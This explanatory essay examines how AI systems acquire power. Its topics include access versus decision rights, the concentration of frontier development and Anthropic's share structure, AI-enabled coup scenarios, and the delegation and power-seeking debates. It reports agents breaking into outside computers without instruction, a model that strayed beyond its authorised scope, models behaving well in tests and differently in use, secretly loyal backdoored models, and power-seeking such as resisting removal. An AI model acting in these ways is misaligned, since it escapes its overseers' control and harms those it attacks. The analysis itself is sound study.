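# Who gives AI systems power: builders, deployers and the delegation of decisions

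## What does it mean to give an AI system power?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software, and it affects the world outside its own machine only through a connection such as a person who reads its output, a program that acts on that output, or an account it can log into. Some people in the debate over AI risk argue that AI gains influence only when humans choose to delegate, which means letting a system make or carry out decisions on someone's behalf. If they are right, the people to watch are those who build and deploy the systems, and for the most capable systems those people work in a few organisations. Critics worry that a system could acquire influence that nobody granted, or that many modest grants could add up to an outcome that nobody chose. People in this dispute use the word "power" to mean several different things, so they can easily misunderstand each other.

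An example shows how they differ. An online retailer uses a large language model, a system that can read and write text and operate other software, to handle refund requests. The retailer keeps the same model throughout and changes only the setup around it.

| Arrangement | What changed | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The model can look up orders and past messages. It cannot alter a record or pay anyone. | An engineer at the retailer, who issued a login that permits reading and nothing else |
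| Right to recommend | The model proposes "refund" or "refuse" for each request, with a reason. A clerk decides. | The head of customer service, who rewrote the procedure |
| Right to pay up to $500 | The model pays smaller refunds without asking. Larger ones go to the clerk. | The head of finance, who approved the limit, and an engineer, who connected a payment tool that rejects larger sums |
| Unrestricted account access | The model can send any sum from the payment account to any recipient. | An engineer, who replaced the payment tool with the account's full credentials |

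### Capability, access and decision rights

*Capability* is what an AI system can do when it has the means to do it. It is the same in every row of the table. A model that can judge a $40 claim and fill in a payment form already had that ability when it had only read access. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system may excel at mathematics or software engineering and still have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it. Its influence depends on the interfaces it acts through, the permissions it has and who supervises it. A narrow ability can have large consequences through a powerful interface, and a deployer can grant wide permissions to a system that performs poorly.

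*Access* means the tools, data, accounts, money and machines that a system can reach, whether or not anyone allows it to use them. The difference between reach and permission matters most in the last row. Suppose the retailer's written policy still sets the limit at $500. Before the engineer swapped the tools, the payment tool would have rejected a transfer of $50,000. Now the limit holds only as long as the model follows its instructions, makes no serious mistake and isn't tricked by a customer. The engineer may have seen the change as a repair, perhaps because the old tool kept failing on foreign currencies. The swap greatly increased the model's access, though nobody meant to give it more authority.

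A *decision right* is the recognised permission to settle a given question on behalf of a person or organisation. It exists because people recognise it, whether in a contract, in a job description or by custom. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, a study of research teams that mix people and AI systems, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) treat authority as specific to each action. A participant may have permission to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect, stop, reassign or escalate, and may have one of these permissions without the others. They note that an AI "critic" can find a flaw in the work but have no authority to halt it. Similarly, the refund model with a $500 limit has the right to settle small claims, but not to rewrite the refund policy or raise its own limit.

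A model can also have a decision right without access. If the head of finance signs the memo on Monday and the engineer connects the payment tool on Thursday, for three days the model has a right it cannot exercise. Capability can be missing too, since the retailer could give the same $500 limit to a ten-line script that approves every request.

*Power* is the ability to bring about significant effects in the world, through any mix of capability, access and authority. A model with the full credentials has more power than one with the capped tool, because it could empty the account. But a system with no payment access and no right to decide anything can also have power, if the people who do decide always follow its advice. Economists explained why people might do this long before language models existed.

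### Formal and real authority

Economists describe delegation as a relation between a *principal* and an *agent*, who makes or carries out a decision on the principal's behalf. Here the retailer is the principal. (In computing, "AI agent" has a narrower meaning, a system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal.) Delegation saves the principal's attention, but it creates risk when the two parties' objectives diverge and the agent's behaviour is hard to monitor, according to the older literature summarised in *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026).

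Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, drew the distinction that matters most for AI, between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control over what the organisation decides. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Similarly, a country's president really controls only a small share of the executive branch's decisions.

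The gap between formal and real authority depends on who has information. In their account, a principal hires an agent to look into several possible projects and recommend one. Either of them may learn what the projects would yield. If the principal learns this, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the agent proposed, so her formal authority is also real. If she doesn't, and their interests overlap enough, she does best to approve the agent's proposal, because a blind choice could easily be worse. The agent then has real authority without formal authority. Urgency makes this more likely, and so does overload, because a principal with too many matters to decide has little time to inform herself about any of them.

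Aghion and Tirole's reasoning applies to the retailer's second arrangement, in which the model recommends and a clerk decides. Suppose the clerk receives forty cases an hour, which leaves ninety seconds for each, and sees only a two-line summary of each case, while the model has processed the order history, the photographs of the broken kettle and the customer's earlier complaints. The clerk may overrule any recommendation, and may sometimes do so when work is slow. The rest of the time, approving is sensible, even for a diligent clerk. Real authority over most refunds has therefore moved to the model and to whoever wrote its instructions, although the organisation chart hasn't changed. Zheng and colleagues make a similar observation about research, where whoever controls which hypotheses and evidence come forward can shape a decision without any right of final approval. Experiments can test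 how often human approval fails in this way and what helps.

When the retailer lets the model pay refunds of up to $500, it also gives the model some formal authority. Aghion and Tirole use the word "delegation" only when the principal cannot overrule the agent's choice. Each refund comes close to that, because money is hard to get back once it has reached a customer. But the head of finance can cancel the model's authority to pay future refunds at any time.

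The analogy between software and an employee has limits. Aghion and Tirole's finding that authority makes agents show more initiative depends on the agent having a personal stake, such as perks or a better career. There is little reason to expect a refund model to try harder because it has a budget. The argument about information applies more easily to software, since it requires only that the principal know less than the adviser and that the adviser's proposals sometimes differ from what the principal would have chosen. With a commercial AI system, some of that difference can come from a developer that knows nothing about the retailer's customers.

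### The people behind a refund

Suppose the model pays a customer $85 overnight. No one approved the payment, but it depended on choices several people had made. The *developer* trained the model, which shaped how it weighs a customer's story against a store's rules. The *deployer*, here the retailer, wrote its instructions, connected it to the payment tool and set the limit. The *user*, a customer service supervisor, assigned it the night's queue of claims.

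Park describes nearly the same chain for AI systems that advise managers. Vendors fix a model's values through training, organisations configure prompts and workflows, and users frame the questions and apply their own judgement. A deploying organisation can influence its configuration and its users, but it cannot undo the vendor's training. Park calls this "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose boundaries a different organisation sets. For example, a retailer that dislikes how a commercial model handles refunds can rewrite the instructions, tighten the model's permissions or switch vendors, but it cannot retrain the model's underlying values the way an employer can change a clerk's training, pay or supervision.

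Park models the influence of instructions as a budget, a cap on how far any wording or context can move a model's recommendations from those it gives under neutral wording. The budget is measured in nats, a unit of distance between two sets of probabilities. If a model favours one of two options 90 per cent of the time under neutral wording, bringing it to even odds takes about 0.51 nats. At 99 per cent it takes 1.61, and at 99.9 per cent 2.76. A deployer therefore needs a larger budget to flip a recommendation when the model's starting preference is stronger.

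Park then tested models on twenty two-option business decisions. The clearest comparison used Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, the stage at which a developer tunes a model towards chosen values such as honesty and harm avoidance. After that training, the model was substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. The commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so, but that evidence is indirect because outsiders cannot test the versions that came before training. The scenarios involved advice rather than payments, so they bear on what a model will recommend, not on what it can access. The deployer mostly controls access. The developer had to build a model that can operate tools, but the retailer made all four changes in the refund table without needing the developer's help.

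The three roles need not belong to three parties. A firm that downloads an open model and does its own alignment training takes over part of the developer's role, and a developer that uses its own systems in-house fills all three. The chain can also grow longer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot sends a request to a specialist medical agent, which makes the chatbot that agent's user. The person who asked the question is then two steps away from the action. Even an ordinary conversation with a chatbot involves more than two parties. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, call such relationships "layered" because the company that provides the system shapes what passes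 between the chatbot and the user.

### From advice to acting alone

Many arrangements lie between a system that only advises and one that acts by itself, and engineers have graded them since the 1970s. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles. Engineers could not yet build fully independent robots, so the practical question was how much of the operator's work to pass to a computer. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels, from human control to computer autonomy. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and they never meant the scale as a design guide.

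Feng and colleagues offer a recent scale for AI agents, with five levels that they name after the part left to the user. They take one agent with a fixed model and fixed tools, give it one request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and vary only the user's involvement:

- **Operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked.
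- **Collaborator.** The two share a plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for preferences and advice. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take the work over directly.
- **Approver.** The agent comes to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on a consequential step.
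- **Observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Because the model and tools never change, the exercise supports Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design decision a developer can make separately from capability. Others have adopted their scale, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a risk framework for companies' in-house agents. Some other scales use confusingly similar labels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, presents the scale alongside an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, in which the "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a human calls on it, whereas for Feng and colleagues the consultant is the human and the agent leads.

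The refund arrangements fit the five levels only roughly. With read-only access, a clerk who asks the model to find an order is an operator. The right to recommend could fall near either end of the scale. A clerk who works through the claim and asks the model for a second opinion is still an operator, while one who only signs off claims the model has worked through is an approver, one step from the top. A manager could describe both as "the AI recommends and a person decides". Under the $500 limit, the clerk is an observer for small claims and an approver for large ones, so the same model runs at two levels at once. Those two levels can differ little in practice. Feng and colleagues judge that an agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs a single click of approval first.

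Shneiderman (2020) objects to using a single ladder. He treats the degree of automation and the degree of human control as separate dimensions, and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. The capped payment tool is a modest example, because the model settles small claims unsupervised while the retailer still sets the maximum payment for each one.

Replacing that tool with the full credentials need not change the model's place on the autonomy scale. The clerk can still approve every claim above $500 and read the log for the rest. Feng and colleagues account for this by distinguishing autonomy from agency, their term for the capacity to act, which grows with an agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. The refund model with full credentials could request approval for every large payment and still be able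 to empty the account through a single error.

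## Who ends up holding AI capabilities, and why?

The retailer in the refund example rents its model. It decides what the model can access, but the developer decides how capable the model is. Only a few companies can build models at the frontier, the highest level of capability at a given time, and the reasons are mostly economic. One of these companies, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, gives figures for what frontier AI costs and sets out who may direct the company.

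### Why capability collects

A developer pays much of the cost of a model before the first customer uses it. Training and the experiments that precede it, many of which fail, require large numbers of specialised chips. After that, each additional customer costs only the computing needed to answer their requests. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, and $2.38 billion to serving paying customers. The $5.93 billion is closer to the cost of staying competitive for six months than to the cost of a single training run, because it covers more than one model and more than training. It was about five times the figure for the same months of 2025.

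Such costs favour whoever sells the most. Anthropic's revenue in the half-year was $16.29 billion, so training, research and internal use took about 36 cents of each dollar. A rival with the same research programme and a tenth of the revenue would have spent $3.64 on these for every dollar it earned. It could survive only with investors willing to cover the difference, or with a parent company that makes its money elsewhere, as Google's does.

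Companies also have to turn money into chips and data centres, which take time to build. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are buying them on a scale that few others can match. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), the four companies' capital spending on AI reached $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and should come close to $750 billion for the whole year. Even these companies can no longer pay for it all out of their own earnings. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects the largest data-centre operators to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027.

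Anthropic rents most of its computing power. By the time of its listing, it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Some contracts cover chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, so a newcomer planning a model for those years is already competing with Anthropic for hardware.

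The owners of the hardware also gain power over the developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to Anthropic, resell Claude and sell competing models, and Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest investors, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains. All three have been unwilling to supply as much capacity as Anthropic wants, according to the draft prospectus described in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models. That contract is worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and from early 2027 either side can end it on 90 days' notice.

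The developer is also the first to use what it builds. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, it said thousands of its employees were already using the model, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. In one of Google's examples, a team of Argon agents found ways to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory across the company's data centres. No customer had the model at that point, so only Google was getting cheaper computing from it.

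Sales of one model help pay for the next. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after marketing and partner fees as well. Research and computing for future models cost more than what remained, and the company made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year. Investors cover the shortfall because revenue is growing so fast. The share sale and a private placement alongside it raised $107.3 billion. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company could go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold in a year when it had planned for tenfold, because it orders computing so far ahead.

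The last step is the least certain. Large developers already use their best models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. If this greatly shortens development, a lead of a few months could widen instead of closing. But automated researchers need chips for their experiments, and Anthropic's customers already want more computing than the company has. Anthropic can't use the chips it gives to automated research to serve customers, which limits how fast a lead could compound even if the models were excellent researchers.

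### Who gets the strongest models first

Until 2026, developers usually sold their new flagship models to anyone who would pay. Since then, several have released their strongest models first, and sometimes only, to customers they chose.

Anthropic set the pattern in April 2026 when it held Claude Mythos Preview back from general sale. The model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and Anthropic gave it to selected companies that defend software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers found them. The newsletter writer thezvi approved in *AI #163*, but pointed out that Anthropic could have used the model itself to break into almost anyone's systems, a decision that was up to Anthropic.

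In June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reports that the US government approved the partners under an executive order on AI, with broader access to follow. In September OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra more widely but reserved its full cyber functions for a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

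The first users of Argon outside Google were cybersecurity organisations in the company's Fairwind programme. Google vets each organisation, limits use to approved teams and forbids them to resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Paying customers were to follow, but Google gave them no date, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*.

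Two releases in November went further, because each gave some customers abilities that others cannot buy. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to selected customers in its access tier for authorised security work. OpenAI says the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and that 588 of them were previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. On the same day OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every customer in that tier.

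Four days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its verification. Some business customers reach Mythos through a security product instead. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model at the same price, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology in Mythos. An unverified customer therefore pays for a model with abilities that its safeguards block them from using. The developer controls which of the model's abilities a customer can use, and access to more tools does not make up for the blocked ones.

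A developer can also withhold a model from everyone outside the organisation. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

The case for restricted release is good where defenders need a head start, because attackers can't exploit a vulnerability that defenders have already repaired. The drawback is that a private company decides which hospitals, banks and governments count as defenders, and it always includes itself. In *AI*, an essay on who should control the technology, Parekh (2026) treats Glasswing as the responsible version of an arrangement in which a few laboratories decide for everyone.

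### Who controls the developers

Anthropic's prospectus is unusually informative about who controls the company, because Anthropic wrote its rules expecting that control to matter. Its five classes of shares separate ownership from voting power. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explain who can make which decisions.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
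| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general shareholder matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general shareholder matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board; generally no vote on anything else |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
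| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

The trust fills four of the seven seats on the board. Founder LLC's 50.1 per cent of the vote decides who fills the other three and whether shareholder proposals pass. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven founders can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. With all five in place, twelve trustees and founders would hold the decisive votes in a company that investors valued at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading. An investor who bought every Class A share on the market could not outvote them.

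The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, but they can replace directors, and a board can ordinarily replace a chief executive. They could therefore bring about his removal, though slowly. They would also have to know that something was wrong. Aghion and Tirole's point about principals who lack information applies here, since much of what trustees could learn about an unreleased model would come from the managers they are supposed to check. Those managers also have some influence over the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on the committee that handles nominations and governance, which an exemption for controlled companies allows.

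Anthropic says the structure lets it put its mission before short-term profit. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as those of shareholders. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised at the listing to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required and not to yield to business or political pressure. The votes make that promise easier to keep, because no group of investors can force an early release. They would equally help a founder who wanted to go faster while investors asked for caution, so a good deal depends on the founders' character and on whoever follows them. When most of the founders have left and the Class F share has gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any attempt to take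 over the board.

Other developers concentrate control further. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts Anthropic's seven founders with Elon Musk, who alone held power at SpaceX, the owner of the Grok models, after its own listing in June.

Governments can constrain all of these companies, as the US government did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic has been in court with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Customers and suppliers also have some leverage. About a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2026 came from five customers, and in the first half of the year 48 per cent came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its competitors. This reliance on competitors makes Anthropic less independent than its share structure suggests.

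### What spreads capability

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and retrain the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If that held for every ability, a model that a developer restricted in April would have a freely available equal in August, so restricting release would do little more than delay public access to those abilities.

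But the lag is an average over many tests, and it may be longer for the abilities that developers guard most closely. People who have the weights may also lack the computing power to use them at scale. A hobbyist can run a small open model on a phone, but a larger one needs a data-centre chip that costs as much as a car. Running a hundred thousand copies of the larger model for a month takes the kind of budget described above. Open weights are still a serious check on concentration, because they limit what a developer can charge or forbid. This check depends on companies choosing to keep publishing weights. One such company is the Chinese firm Baidu, which released the weights of a low-cost model in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

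Prices have fallen quickly too. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) sent to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million tokens it generates, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Meta charges 10 cents per million input tokens for Muse Ember, a model for repetitive tasks. Low prices give small firms access to near-frontier capabilities, but they rent that access on terms the developer can change. Google, for example, launched Argon at an introductory price that was due to double.

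Deployers that rent AI models still keep some independence from developers. The retailer owns the order history, the payment account and the relationship with the customer, and no developer can settle a refund without them. The retailer can also change supplier. In early November Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of one independent index, and customers of either could have moved to the other. As long as several developers offer models that perform this similarly, none can dictate terms to a large deployer. This bargaining power protects the retailer's business but gives it no say over what a developer does with unreleased models.

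### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) start from the observation that nobody seizes a country alone, which has long been an obstacle to tyranny. Soldiers have to obey or at least stand aside, and officials have to keep processing orders. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the need to persuade so many people. The report describes three ways a small group might exploit this.

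- **Loyalty to a leader.** A head of state or a military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey him personally. The orders that an officer would once have refused go to a machine that accepts them.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone with control over training builds a hidden allegiance into a model. The government and the army later deploy it in good faith, and it serves them well until the person it is loyal to needs it. If that model helps to train its successors, it may pass the allegiance on.
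- **Exclusive access.** A small group has sole use of systems that are far better than anyone else's at cyber attack, weapons design or political strategy. In effect it employs an enormous expert staff whose members will not leak or resign.

Each route depends on conditions this section has already described. A developer has exclusive access to a model between finishing it and releasing it, and secret loyalty requires control of training, which only a handful of companies have. The first route depends more on governments, since somebody has to give the machines their place in the chain of command. In all three, people use AI systems to pursue their own ambitions, so the dangerous model is one that does exactly what its controller wants.

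Developers train models to refuse such work. A test called the Dictatorship Eval measures how well models resist requests that would help an authoritarian. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored 84 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 59, Grok 23 and DeepSeek 8. Thezvi, who reports the scores, notes that a would-be dictator could disguise most of the work as separate, harmless requests. He also thinks defenders have an advantage, because a plotter who is caught once may lose access permanently. That advantage applies to outside customers but offers little protection against the head of an AI company, who could order a version without the refusals. Mythos 5.2 shows that a developer can already supply one underlying model with different safeguards to different users.

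Experts take the broader danger of centralised power seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over several rounds, showing each person the others' reasons between rounds. The experts rated the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks. They put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years above 10 per cent, even if governments and companies took practical steps against it. This supports the coup argument less than it seems to, because power can be centralised without a coup, and "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or severe damage to democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the numbers are averages of opinion.

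There are good reasons to doubt the argument, at least for the next few years. Exclusive access has to last long enough to be used, and any one group's advantage is short when several developers are near the frontier and open models are a few months behind. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's case is much stronger if AI research speeds itself up, because a lead of months could then be decisive. The shortage of chips is a reason to doubt that this speed-up will happen quickly. Armies still consist mostly of people, and replacing them would take years of public budgets and procurement. A secret loyalty could be prepared sooner, but the plotter could not easily test it without revealing it.

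Parekh thinks power is more likely to pass to a few people through slower, legal means. He argues that when the leading laboratories ask governments to control the pace of AI, a few companies and regulators set the rules, which tend to keep the number of companies small. On this view, some safety measures add to the concentration of power that Davidson and his colleagues fear.

Their remedies include rules that forbid models to assist a coup, audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to the strongest systems. Shared access is the hardest to reconcile with restricted release, because a model that can write exploits for Linux is dangerous whether many people control it or only one does. A partial answer is to choose recipients who can check one another. A developer could give early access to a legislature's technical staff, outside auditors and rival companies' security teams as well as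 its own customers. Anthropic chose Glasswing's recipients to defend software, and a group meant to oversee Anthropic would need different members.

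## Can an AI system gain power that nobody gave it?

In each of the coup scenarios, someone decides to use an AI system and the system obeys. Some researchers think AI systems only ever get power this way, because a system can do only what people have equipped it to do, so the danger comes from the people. Others think a capable enough system could get power for itself. The dispute was mostly theoretical until 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. Both sides cited the break-ins as evidence for their view.

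### The delegation argument

At its strongest, the argument that AI gains power only through delegation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system affects the world only through access, such as a person who reads its output, an account it can log into or a machine it can operate.
2. People provide that access. They build the system, run it on their computers and connect it to other things.
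3. Whatever people provide, they can withhold at the start and withdraw later.
4. An AI system therefore has only the power that people give it and go on giving it.

Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, has argued along these lines since the 1990s. "Robots are fully owned by us," she wrote in *Robots should be slaves* (2010), adding that people determine a robot's goals, directly or by deciding how it will acquire its intelligence. In a blog post, *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, she says that humans have "full authorship" over robots' abilities and goals. She argues that robots don't kill or replace people, because other people use the robots to do so.

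Her main concern is blame, because talk of "killer robots" draws attention away from the army or company that built them. In May 2026, Bryson warned in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* that if society gave responsibility to anything a company can manufacture and copy quickly, it would become "a vector of power for capital". She also defends the third premise. Bryson and Theodorou think the legal and technical problems of keeping control are fairly well understood, but the political will to hold people accountable is missing. Bryson took a similar position on military AI in a recent book chapter about NATO, according to Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026).

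Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, gives a different reason for confidence. While he was still at Meta, The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reported his view that people confuse intelligence with dominance. He argues that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that people climb hierarchies because of an urge to dominate, which varies from person to person. He attributes that urge to evolution and expects engineers to leave it out of AI. In October 2026 he told Fortune that the year's rogue agents came from leaky sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments for testing software (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Forlini (2026) covered the same interview under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

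Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish capability from power in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). One of their diagrams compares two accounts of how rising capability might lead to a loss of control. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, explains the difference. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, tend to assume that a more capable system will also be more powerful, so they look for ways to keep it under control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, and they look for safety in the institutions, incentives and regulations that surround a system.

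Their critics doubt that this will go on working. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, summarizes its argument as saying that AI's effects arrive gradually, so AI is continuous with past technologies and is therefore a normal one. But effects that arrive gradually at first need not stay gradual, and the reply rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. This objection doesn't dispute that even an extraordinarily capable system needs some connection to the world. The disagreement is over whether people will keep control of those connections.

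### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that AI gets its power from people may mean any of these:

- *Origin.* Every action an AI system takes traces back to something people did.
- *Authorisation.* Whenever an AI system exercises power, someone entitled to permit it has done so.
- *Control.* People could have withheld the power, and they can still take it back.

An AI system's power does originate with people, but this is less reassuring than it seems. If a man leaves his gate open and his dog bites a cyclist, the bite traces back to him, and he may well have to pay for it. But he didn't choose it, and perhaps couldn't have stopped it once the dog was in the street. Similarly, if an AI system escaped human control altogether, its actions would still trace back to the engineers who built it and switched it on. Its power would have a human origin in the worst case as well as the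 best, so that origin is no reason to expect either.

Bryson asks who should answer for harm. *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* derives the answer from the word "artificial", which means that people made the thing and are responsible for it by default. Bryson does not accept ignorance as an excuse either. In reply to a reader of her blog post, she argued that deliberately failing to intervene is itself a form of action.

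An AI system can have power that nobody authorised it to use, as the refund example shows. If the model used the full credentials the engineer gave it to pay out more than the retailer's written limit, it would be doing something nobody had permitted. Handing over the credentials makes such a payment possible, but does not authorise it. Similarly, a hotel that gives a cleaner a master key makes it possible for her to take a guest's watch, but does not authorise the theft.

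The claim that people control an AI system's power matters most for safety, and only evidence can settle it. Whether people could have withheld a power depends partly on who they are. OpenAI can decide what its agents may access, but a company those agents might attack has no say in that decision. Taking the power back depends on people noticing that a system has it, being able to cut it off, and being willing to accept the losses that follow.

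Control can also weaken without any new grant. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between the capabilities of AI systems and the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them:

*G(t) = C*<sub>AI</sub>*(t) − C*<sub>control</sub>*(t)*

Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so for now the formula is shorthand. A widening gap doesn't necessarily mean trouble either, since the safeguards may have started with plenty of margin. Suppose the developer replaces the retailer's model with a stronger version and leaves the instructions, credentials and logs as they were. If the new version can find uses for those credentials that the old one couldn't, the system has gained power although the retailer has granted it nothing more. The formula does bring out this kind of gain, which is easy to miss in the delegation argument.

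People give an AI system its first access, but the system may be able to use that access to get more. An agent with an internet connection might break into a computer whose owner has never heard of the agent, or persuade a stranger to give it a password. The people most worried about AI are thinking mainly of this later access.

### Why a system might seek power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known version of that worry in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His argument has six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

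1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems will make and carry out plans, and will model the effects of having power well enough to take them into account.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy.
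4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, and together they will do great damage, say more than $1 trillion worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps these steps onto its own list of claims. It includes the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI and be able to tell training apart from real use. Without that awareness, a system could not easily behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

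The fourth step relies on an idea called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal, so a system that plans well will tend to find them useful. In one of Carlsmith's examples, engineers put an AI system in charge of an electrical grid that serves two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one of them during certain storms. The system is pursuing the wrong goal and causing harm, but it isn't seeking power. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to work out how to supply its preferred town, or if it resisted the engineers who came to remove it from the grid.

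The grid example weakens LeCun's reply. A system could seek more computing power and try to keep running without any urge to dominate, because both would help it deliver electricity. LeCun needs to show that engineers can reliably give systems objectives for which such behaviour is never worthwhile, or prevent it when it is.

Carlsmith's early evidence came from a game of hide and seek that OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play in a space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned strategies that depended on getting hold of the blocks and ramps and locking them in place. Carlsmith admits that the environment was very simple and that it isn't clear how much planning the agents did. Still, the experiment shows that training agents to do one thing can lead them to seize resources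 when nobody asked them to.

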